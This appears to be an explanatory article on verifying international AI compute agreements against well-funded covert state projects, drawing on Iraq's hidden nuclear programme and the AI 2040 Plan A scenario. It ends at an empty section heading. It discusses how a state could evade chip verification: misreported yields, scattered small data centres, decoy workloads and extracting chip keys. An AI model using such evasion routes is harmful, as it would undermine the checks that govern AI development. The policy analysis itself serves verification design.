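# Testing AI compute verification against covert projects that can outspend the verifier

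## What compute verification checks, and what it means to outspend the verifier

Compute verification is a set of methods for checking that the owners of AI chips use them as an agreement requires. "Compute" means computing capacity, which for present-day AI comes from specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres. The methods matter most for international limits on AI, because a government that slows its own developers takes a risk if a rival only pretends to do the same. The hardest case is a state that signs an agreement and then funds a hidden project with at least as much money, talent and secrecy as the verifier has.

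Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, large numbers of chips process a body of data together and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, a finished model answers questions, writes code or runs an agent. Chips that train a model together need fast connections because they constantly exchange adjustments, whereas a finished model can serve users from a small group of chips that sends out little more than text. The two uses overlap because developers run a lot of inference internally to do research and generate data, and some of the output goes back into training. If a rule covered only training, people could dispute what counts as training.

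*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, explains that tracking chips is less intrusive than tracking electricity, algorithms or data, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms and data take up very little space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that few firms make AI chips, so a verifier can follow them from the factory. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several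 months.

### The political setting in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, called for regulation to "pace the frontier" by slowing the training of new models so that safety measures can catch up. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet agreed to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

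The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these agreements limits AI development or grants a right of inspection. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,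 thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

An agreement with China may not be necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and argues that the United States could restrict its own companies without losing the lead. Auditors would then only have to verify domestic companies, which is much easier than verifying a rival state with its own intelligence service.

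Even if the two states want a mutual limit, the tools to verify it are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres restart.

### Prover, verifier and the four subgoals

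Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover owns the chips and has to show that it complies, and the verifier checks. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a government or an outside body. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. In a US-China agreement, each state would be both prover and verifier.

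The process starts with declarations. The prover tells the verifier which large clusters of chips it owns and what it has run on them, including models, data and code. Much of this is commercially or militarily sensitive, so Baker and colleagues want the checks to run inside equipment that both sides trust and that lets out only a small result, such as pass or fail. They split the verifier's job into four subgoals:

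- Declared uses are accurate (subgoal 1.A). The prover really did the training or inference that it reported.
- Declared uses have the required properties (1.B). A prover can report honestly and still break the rules, for example by listing training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices.
- Declared clusters have no hidden uses (2.A). A prover might report most of what a data centre did and keep quiet about the rest.
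- No hidden clusters exist (2.B). These might sit inside a known data centre or stand alone, and the subgoal also covers large numbers of chips scattered over many places.

If all four claims hold, every large-scale use of chips complies, except that a prover could commit half a violation in a declared cluster and half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this small gap by setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the whole, for instance at half.

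Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes much the same division for company audits. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see do what the company claims, and that there are no hidden uses of compute. He argues that nearly every proposal for pacing AI depends on both checks, including proposals that never mention chips. For example, a rule that delays the internal use of new models does little if the company can run them on unmonitored machines.

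Baker and colleagues estimate the strength of a whole regime by its weakest subgoal, because a prover needs only one way to cheat and a rational one will choose the route where the verifier is least likely to catch it. They note that this assumes no practical consideration, such as high cost, pushes the prover towards a riskier route. A poor prover may have to use whichever route it can afford, but a rich one comes close to satisfying the assumption. The verifier therefore has to take seriously the gaps that it could reasonably ignore with other opponents because they are expensive to exploit.

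### Detection and false alarms

The detection probability is the chance that the verifier flags a given violation within a given time. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a verifier checks 200 declared clusters a year and two of them hide a violation. With a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it can expect 1.8 correct flags and 9.9 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. A test that requires stronger evidence before flagging might lower the false-alarm rate to 1% but catch only 60% of violations. The verifier could then expect 1.2 correct flags and about two false ones. It could act on those flags more easily, but it would miss more violations.

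The prover can make a violation harder to detect by weakening the traces it leaves. It can also raise the false-alarm rate by filling its honest clusters with odd but innocent behaviour, until the verifier either has more false alarms than it can handle or loosens the test.

The time limit in the definition matters as much as the percentage. If the chance of detection stays constant over time, a check that catches 90% of violations within a year catches about 68% within six months and 44% within three. For a covert training run that takes three months, the relevant figure is 44%.

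How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the test-ban talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspection.

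For AI, at least one paper has estimated how small the remaining error could get. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular audits of how AI companies divide their chips between research, customers and other uses. They argue that a basic audit would fail once companies had a strong motive to cheat, but that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. Their argument is about companies, and nobody has yet tested it against a state. If the 6% is read as a share of computing capacity, it equals 60,000 H100e out of a million, well above the "thousands" of chips at which Baker and colleagues begin to call a project large-scale.

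The usual remedy for an imperfect check is to add a second one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers that they consider largely independent: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If two independent checks each miss 30% of violations, together they miss 9%. This calculation no longer holds when one cause defeats both checks, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If a compromised supplier built parts for both devices, the combined miss rate would return to 30%, and a well-funded opponent has a strong incentive to look for such a supplier.

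### The covert adversary

Much of the writing on verification assumes, often without saying so, that the prover cheats only where it expects to get away with it. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. The term comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (journal version 2010), and Goyal, Mohassel and Smith credit them with introducing the model in *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*. Aumann and Lindell cite earlier work with related ideas, including t-detectability, the property that no group of a given size can cheat without being detected.

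Aumann and Lindell studied secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other jointly compute something, such as the result of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Researchers had mostly designed for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious adversary may do anything. Protecting against semi-honest adversaries takes little computation but gives weak security, and protecting against malicious ones was usually too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell placed the covert adversary between these two. It will break the rules, but it weighs the benefit against the risk of getting caught. They thought this was a fair description of many business, political and diplomatic settings.

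Under their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic construction, one party sends two encrypted versions of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten versions give ε = 9/10. The definition guarantees only detection, so a cheater may still succeed even when caught. It also ties the chance of detection to the chance of cheating, because a party that cheats one time in a hundred can't be caught more often than that.

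Arms control has to reckon with another kind of prover, one that will accept exposure once it has gained enough. The difference shows up in a simple calculation. Let $G$ be the value of the violation to the prover, $L$ the loss it suffers if the verifier catches it, and $p$ the detection probability. If detection also wipes out the gain, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$pL > (1-p)G.$$

At $p = 0.9$, a penalty above one ninth of $G$ is enough. If the prover keeps the gain after detection, the condition becomes $pL > G$, and the penalty has to exceed about 1.1 times $G$, ten times as much. Raising $p$ to 0.99 cuts the required penalty to about a hundredth of $G$ if the prover loses the gain, but barely changes it if the prover keeps the gain, so a more sensitive check does little to deter a prover that keeps it. The verifier has to detect that prover's violation before the gain arrives, or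 its government has to be able to impose a very large loss.

People disagree about whether advanced AI offers such a gain. Daley's reference case is a US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. He thinks this agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expects this has little reason to accept monitoring, and a signatory that comes to expect it later has a reason to break out.

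### Three meanings of "outspend"

The statement that a covert project can outspend the verifier might mean any of three things, and they have different consequences.

A covert project might have a larger total budget than the verifier. But most of that money goes on chips, power and staff, which don't help hide the project, and a bigger project usually leaves more evidence to find.

The covert project might have a larger evasion budget, meaning it spends more on hiding than the verifier spends on looking. This is the more relevant comparison, but it is hard to make because much of the cost of hiding never appears as a separate item. For example, a project that runs $40 billion of chips at half their normal efficiency to avoid notice gives up $20 billion of capacity.

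Or the covert project might have a better exchange rate, meaning that each dollar it spends on hiding forces the verifier to spend more than a dollar to restore the previous chance of detection. Suppose a project spends $2 billion on evasion. If each of those dollars costs the verifier three, the verifier needs another $6 billion. At ten cents per dollar, the verifier needs only $200 million, so the project can spend ten times as much as the verifier without lowering the chance of detection. The rate can differ between subgoals, and a sensible cheater will spend where it is most favorable.

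In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the rate favours the checker. Preparing ten versions of the computation instead of two cuts the chance of undetected cheating from one half to one tenth. The cheater can't improve those odds by spending more, as long as the encryption holds and it can't learn in advance which versions the other party will open. Random replay of recorded AI computations similarly relies on the cheater not knowing in advance what will be checked.

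### What money buys, and what it buys poorly

A rich project can split its chips among many small sites and accept the waste caused by slow connections between them. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large training runs would push cheaters towards this kind of highly distributed training. They conclude that a verifier facing a well-resourced state may have to monitor fairly small data centres, since several groups of around 5,000 chips could together do one large training run.

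A covert project can also spend money on decoys, such as code and data designed to pass a partial re-run of the declared work. Baker and colleagues list recognising these among the problems that researchers still have to solve. The project can also buy custom hardware. Some proposals have each chip prove its location with a secret key stored inside it, and a laboratory that extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Well-paid and carefully chosen staff are harder for an inspector to persuade to inform on the project, which matters because whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

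Even a well-funded project may not be able to buy enough chips when they are scarce. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing capacity by renting chips abroad. For the capacity that can train the most advanced models, the rented share is about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. On 16 November the US government issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese firms. If Chinese developers could easily buy enough chips outright, they would have less reason to depend on data centres that the US can regulate. This evidence is limited because smugglers do get some chips through and enforcement of the new rule is uncertain. It also applies less to a hidden American project, which could find hardware much more easily.

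Time is also hard to buy. A project can shorten its period of exposure by running more chips at once, but then it has more chips to hide. It can instead wait, since Baker and colleagues point out that violations get easier as chips improve and algorithms need fewer of them. But a project meant to win a lead may then finish after the lead has stopped mattering.

The silence of thousands of people may be the hardest thing for a covert project to buy. If each of 2,000 insiders independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is about 86%. Lowering that to 10% would require an individual chance of about one in 19,000. Salaries and screening might achieve some of that reduction, but a state has cheaper methods. The calculation assumes that an insider who wants to talk can reach someone outside, and a government that controls its employees'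 phones, travel and families can often prevent this.

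## Iraq before 1991: a covert programme beside inspected sites

Iraq kept a nuclear weapons project of about 27,000 people secret for most of the 1980s. Much of the early work took place at a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year without finding anything wrong. This is one of the best-documented cases of a covert project with more money than its verifier, as Iraq was spending several times as much on the project as the IAEA spent on inspections worldwide.

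### Counting uranium at Tuwaitha

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and let the IAEA check. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapon designers want around 90%. The IAEA tracks this material because, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting it is the hardest step, while designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple.

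It does this much as an auditor checks a bank. The state declares its stock and keeps records, and inspectors measure what is there and compare. For any period they calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have diverted material to a weapon. The agency aimed to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium), before the state could turn the material into a weapon. For fresh highly enriched uranium, that meant within about a month. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) later examined whether the agency's system could achieve this.

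In Iraq the inspectors applied the method at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what Iraq had declared there, mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Together they took up little more than a quarter of the site. The declared fuel was where it should have been, and the accounts balanced.

The accounts balanced because Iraq based its weapons programme on uranium they did not cover. In July 1991 it admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted from its own phosphate ores. None of this was included in the material balance equation, so more precise measurements would not have revealed it. The IAEA had the authority to request a special inspection elsewhere in a country. But according to Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's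 Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, an account by two of the 1991 inspectors, the agency had never used that authority, and no treaty member had ever asked for such an inspection in Iraq or supplied data that would justify one. A witness in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* recalled that the agency used to rate Iraq's cooperation as "exemplary", which was accurate for the inspected locations.

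Iraq also cheated a little inside the inspected area. It secretly separated about six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. Half came from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from its checks and half from a fuel bundle meant for display.

A far more serious threat to the declared fuel came in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) describes a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. The project was several months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. But if inspectors come twice a year, a six-month project can begin just after one visit and be nearly finished by the next. More money would have helped here, because the IAEA could have paid for monthly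 visits.

### A method that experts had written off

The main secret effort used electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more sharply than uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. The United States used such machines in the Second World War and then abandoned them for a cheaper process.

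Iraq chose electromagnetic separation in 1981, after Israel bombed one of its reactors. Albright writes that the method was attractive because published papers described it in detail, the main equipment was not on export-control lists, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. But it was expensive, needed many workers and wasted uranium. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had decided against gaseous diffusion, which replaced electromagnetic separation in the United States, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. Iraq accepted an inefficient process because it was easier to hide, just as a covert AI project might accept slow connections between scattered chips.

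The choice worked even better than Iraq could have expected. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major error by national intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. The experts remembered the machines of the 1940s and did not allow for how modern electronics and computer-controlled manufacturing could improve them. Some still found the programme hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it.

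Iraq built its main plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, at an estimated cost of $2-3 billion, and began a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. By early 1991, 8 of the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were running. The full plant might have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year, but Albright found that the machines broke down often and that the whole electromagnetic programme had produced only about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium. Despite the money spent on this large hidden industry, Iraq still had no bomb after a decade. Albright thinks Tarmiya could not have produced the material for a first one before 1992 or 1993, and probably not until a year or two after that.

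### Comparing the budgets

Davis and Kay put the programme's total value between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5-10 billion, or $0.5-1 billion a year. IAEA's *The Agency's Budget for 1990* (1989) lists $54.2 million for safeguards, the agency's term for these inspections and accounts, or $57.8 million including outside funds. Iraq was therefore spending roughly 9 to 17 times as much as the IAEA spent on safeguards worldwide. Albright's figure is lower, at "more than $1 billion", but it covers only enrichment. Spread over the same ten years, that minimum is still about 1.7 times the IAEA's annual safeguards budget.

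Iraq got only a small part of the IAEA's inspection effort. *The Financing of Safeguards* (IAEA, 1990) projected 194 inspectors for 962 installations in 1991. The agency planned about 900 days of inspection for 175 research reactors and similar facilities, or around five days each. At that rate, Iraq's two reactors would have received about ten days of inspection a year.

Member states had held the IAEA's budget at zero real growth since 1985, and at the agency's 1989 conference one delegate warned that the amount of material to safeguard would rise by about 39% by 1994. Even so, a larger budget would probably not have exposed Tarmiya, because inspectors went only to declared locations. Twice the money would have paid for more visits to the same quarter of Tuwaitha, and Iraq could avoid inspection by putting a building outside the declared area, at almost no extra cost.

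Iraq did spend some money on hiding the programme from other observers. It ordered large iron magnet parts from Europe as rough castings, with specifications that would not arouse suspicion, and machined them in Iraq. It also left Tarmiya without air defences or rows of fences, though it had closed the whole surrounding area to outsiders. Neither measure can have used much of the programme's budget, which was $5 billion or more.

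The comparison with the IAEA also leaves out the intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, whose combined budgets were far larger than Iraq's. If they count as part of the verifier, Iraq did not outspend it. These agencies had suspected a weapons programme, but *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards* concludes that they and others grossly underestimated it. Davis and Kay suggest that American sympathy for Iraq during its war with Iran may have helped the programme. They add that governments would not have offered the IAEA intelligence in those years, and that the IAEA would probably have refused it. The IAEA therefore inspected Iraq's nuclear sites without intelligence from these agencies, which had no right to enter the sites themselves.

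The Iraqi case is therefore weak evidence that a covert project can succeed by outspending a determined verifier, because nobody was searching hard. It is much better evidence that a verifier's budget matters little when its rules keep it away from the sites where the violation happens.

### How the programme came to light

The search began only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes and gave inspectors, in theory, unlimited access and the right to stop any movement in or out of a site. The IAEA now used intelligence from governments.

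The allies had already been lucky during the war, when an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Before that, the allies had thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory.

The first inspectors reached Iraq on 14 May 1991. Iraq told them that Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but they noticed that its power supply was far too large for that. During their visit a defector left the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. After the inspectors left, aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the wartime American programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and it became clear that the discs were probably magnets.

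On 23 June inspectors tried to enter the military base where the equipment was. Guards kept them out for three days, and by the time they got in, the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another base without warning. Guards again refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Their colleagues drove around the base and photographed the magnets while Iraqi security men fired at them. Under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to its enrichment programmes on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first team arrived.

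Laboratory analysis of samples from the sites also did much to disprove Iraq's cover stories, because enrichment and plutonium work leave tiny particles that are hard to clean away. In September a team of 45 found the programme's records in Baghdad, some in buildings across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days, but the inspectors eventually took about 70,000 pages back to Vienna.

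Four years of such inspections did not reveal the crash programme. It became known only after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons work, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges.

The two defections suggest that large secret projects don't always leak quickly. If each of the 27,000 workers had even a one-in-1,000 chance of talking each year, you would expect about 27 leaks a year. Many workers presumably knew only their own small task, and Iraqis who talked risked their lives. The decisive testimony in 1991 came after Iraq had lost a war, when the government was weaker and inspectors were ready to act on what they heard.

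A verifier facing a rich state at peace could still hope for defectors and satellite images, but it could not count on Security Council demands, sanctions or a bombing raid that caused the state to reveal its most important building.

### New powers and a false alarm

The IAEA and its members responded with the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing commitments. The agency approved the model text in 1997. States that accept it declare more activities and facilities, including some facilities that hold no nuclear material. Baker explains that inspectors can also visit suspect sites far more easily than under the older agreements. Environmental sampling, which the IAEA first used in Iraq, became a regular tool. The agency now accepts tips from governments that have spies and satellites.

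Baker finds that this stronger system has had no known major failures. That is encouraging, but states have made few known attempts to cheat under it, and the failure in Iraq was also unknown before 1991. The system also had little funding. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1998 review by the US General Accounting Office, noted that the agency's budget was still held to zero real growth and that it had no long-term plan setting out the cost of the new measures.

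Governments then made the opposite mistake. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and in October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Albright, an independent expert, wrote in his revision that month of deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards a weapon, but reported no evidence that it had bought the material abroad. Inspectors returned in November and found no sign of a revived programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that he could not yet clear Iraq but asked the Security Council for a few more months. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it, and they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

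Part of the American case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, but Iraq wanted them for rockets. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had bought 300 tons of aluminium tube for centrifuge housings before 1991. But analysts who had once missed a real programme had a strong reason to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of another.

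They also had a reason to discount searches that found nothing. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a hidden programme exists, and then a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a real programme, the analyst should lower that figure to about 19%. If it had only a 10% chance, the figure should fall only to about 68%. The inspections of the 1980s had been much closer to the second kind. In early 2003, the right conclusion depended mainly on how good the new inspections were. The inspectors had far less money than the intelligence agencies but could visit the sites, and their assessment turned out to be more accurate.

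In 1991 Iraq destroyed banned items without telling the inspectors, which made its own position worse because it could not later prove that they were gone. The same could easily happen with AI chips. If an owner scraps 10,000 chips with no witness present, the verifier cannot tell them from 10,000 hidden ones, so an honest owner would do well to keep the scrap.

### From uranium to chips

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. He asks in particular for secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and for an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can quickly strengthen. He points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases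 were. A state that accepted this might also agree to disclose its data centres.

Chips are in some ways easier to verify than uranium. Inspectors can count them one by one, as they counted missiles under the US-Soviet treaties, whereas uranium passes through a plant as powder, liquid or gas, and every measurement has some error. Iraq could also get uranium from its own phosphate ores, but a country that can't make advanced chips has to buy them abroad. China is in a stronger position because it has its own chip factories.

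It is much harder to establish what a chip has been used for. Uranium is radioactive, and enriching it leaves particles that inspectors can find after the equipment has gone. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not, and its owner can erase the memory. Baker therefore looks to mechanisms built into the chips, but these would help only with chips the verifier can find and inspect.

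A hidden data centre still needs electricity and cooling, and the power supply at Tarmiya was one of the first clues to what the site was for. Its substation could supply 175 megawatts, enough to run about 125,000 H100 chips at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including the server and cooling. A cluster of 5,000 would need only about 7 megawatts, which many ordinary factories use. Even at Tarmiya, the allies had aerial photographs but misjudged the plant's purpose, and inspectors recognised that the power supply was oversized only when they visited the site.

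The largest difference between Iraq's programme and a covert AI project may be time. Iraq worked for ten years without finishing a bomb, and governments strengthened the inspection system after they discovered that it had failed. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and his second preparation assumes that AI verification can grow in the same way. If a covert training run takes three months, the verifier may not have time to learn from its first mistake.

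The system also has to start from a complete count of chips. An audit that begins with a state's first declaration will miss any chips the state set aside beforehand, just as it would miss Iraq's 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

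## Plan A's simulated Chinese project: hiding chips before an agreement starts

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives one of the few detailed estimates of how many chips a state could set aside before its first declaration. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, the scenario is a recommendation and not a forecast, and superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments did nothing decisive.

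Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers. They then find the chips that already exist and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. After that, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability. They stop for some years at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level to work out how to build stronger ones safely.

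Neither government trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if China signs and then cheats as hard as it can. One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese project that cheats this way, using chips it hid before the deal.

### Estimates of the hidden stock

The group gives several estimates of the hidden stock. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the day after the release, quotes the widest one, which comes from the plan's supplement on covert projects. It applies if China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and runs the operation well, while the US carries out its own part of the plan competently. In that case, the group expects with 80% confidence that China would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation.

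The condition about evidence matters a lot. The US might still notice odd invoices or hear rumours, but a government could well hesitate to abandon a treaty over such evidence after the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e. One of the plan's authors says in a reply that this figure doesn't account for detection, which the commenter found hard to reconcile with the wording about unambiguous evidence. The wording most likely means that the diversion itself leaves no proof, but the US may still find the chips later, once they are drawing power in a building.

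The project in the scenario's Chinese branch is smaller, with about 500,000 H100e. In the comments on the announcement, an author from the AI Futures Project compares this with about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of it used for AI research and development.

Alexander writes that the US could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. That is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so it looks more like a cautious upper bound than a best guess.

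Of 200 million H100e, 1.5 million would be 0.75% and 500,000 would be 0.25%. These shares are rough because the supplement's percentages refer to the world's stock when the deal starts, and that stock grows quickly.

A large state could afford any of these projects. At $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, 500,000 H100e would cost $20 billion and 1.5 million would cost $60 billion. The same capacity should be cheaper by 2029. The difficulty is taking delivery of that many chips without leaving a record the other side can find. If every extra shipment raised the risk of exposure, the number of chips a state could hide wouldn't grow in proportion to its budget.

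### Tracing chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart give reasons for tracing chips from the factory rather than searching for buildings. Another reason is that tracing starts from a known total. An inspector with complete factory records knows how many chips are still missing, while an analyst who has found 40 data centres on satellite images can't tell whether there is a 41st.

The calculation resembles the one that IAEA inspectors used for uranium:

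$$\text{missing} = \text{made} - \text{found} - \text{destroyed under supervision}.$$

The first term comes from the records of several firms. A foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan prints circuits on silicon wafers, a packaging plant joins the finished chips to stacks of fast memory, a server maker installs them, and a customer takes delivery. If the packaging plant has shipped a million chips and customers can account for only 980,000, inspectors know that 20,000 are missing. A state that wants to hide chips therefore needs several companies to make matching false entries in their records. It would struggle to get Nvidia and TSMC to do this, but could much more easily get Huawei, which designs AI chips in China, and SMIC, which makes chips there, to do so.

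The count has to be very accurate. An error of 1% in a world total of 200 million H100e is 2 million, which is more than the median estimate for the whole covert project. To notice 500,000 missing H100e from the world total alone, inspectors would need a count accurate to within 0.25%. A separate balance for each country makes this easier. If China held a tenth of the world's chips, 500,000 would be 2.5% of its stock. But inspectors would also have to know how many chips entered the country, including any not declared at the border.

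Plan A also puts auditors in the factories. They could count the wafers going in and the chips coming out, and check that each factory's machines and material purchases fit its declared output. The weak point is the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a factory processes enough wafers for 10 million H100e a year. If its managers report a yield one percentage point below the real one, they can hide 100,000 H100e a year as scrap. Auditors could test the scrap, or watch the test machines that sort good chips from bad. They can't do either for chips that left the factory before the auditors arrived, which are the ones the covert project in the scenario would take.

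Customs records help only a little, and only where chips cross a border. A server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kg, so 500,000 H100s would weigh roughly 8,000 tonnes and fill about 300 shipping containers. A large port handles tens of thousands of containers a day. Chips that a Chinese company bought legally and then passed to the state wouldn't cross a border.

Investigators can also trace payments. A $20 billion purchase requires buyers, bank transfers and usually some explanation of the buyers' business, and a string of new trading companies with no other business looks suspicious. Tracing works best when the payments pass through banks in countries that cooperate. But a government that moves chips between its own ministries and state firms may not need to make any payments that investigators could trace.

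The other approach is to look for the data centres. Satellites can photograph construction, substations and cooling equipment, and some can measure heat. Alexander thinks this would find most of the world's chips, because they sit in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of compute is in large data centres that a state could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, summarising an interview with him). But the remaining 1% of 200 million H100e is 2 million, which is more than enough for the median covert project.

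Public documents can reveal a lot about data centres that nobody is trying to hide. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the US think tank SCSP, identified more than 750 exaflops of projected Chinese computing capacity, well above official targets. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) A verifier could use a count like this to check a declaration, but it would be much less useful for finding a site that never appeared in a planning application or a tender.

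At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the branch's 500,000 would need 700 megawatts in one place, which is hard to explain away. If chips in 2029 did three times as much work per watt, the total would fall to about 230 megawatts, and the project could also divide the chips among 100 sites of 7 megawatts or less. A verifier looking for such sites would get the false alarms described earlier. If China has 10,000 buildings with roughly the right power supply, and 100 of them are part of the project, a test that flags half of the real sites and 5% of the others would produce 50 correct flags and 495 wrong ones.

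Splitting the project up can also increase the risk of exposure, though, because the verifier has to find only one site to prove that China has cheated. If each of the 100 sites has an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year, the verifier has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The project would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.1% to bring the total below 10%. It might manage that with ordinary-looking factories, but it would also need 100 sets of staff, cables and cover stories.

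### Smuggling as a natural experiment

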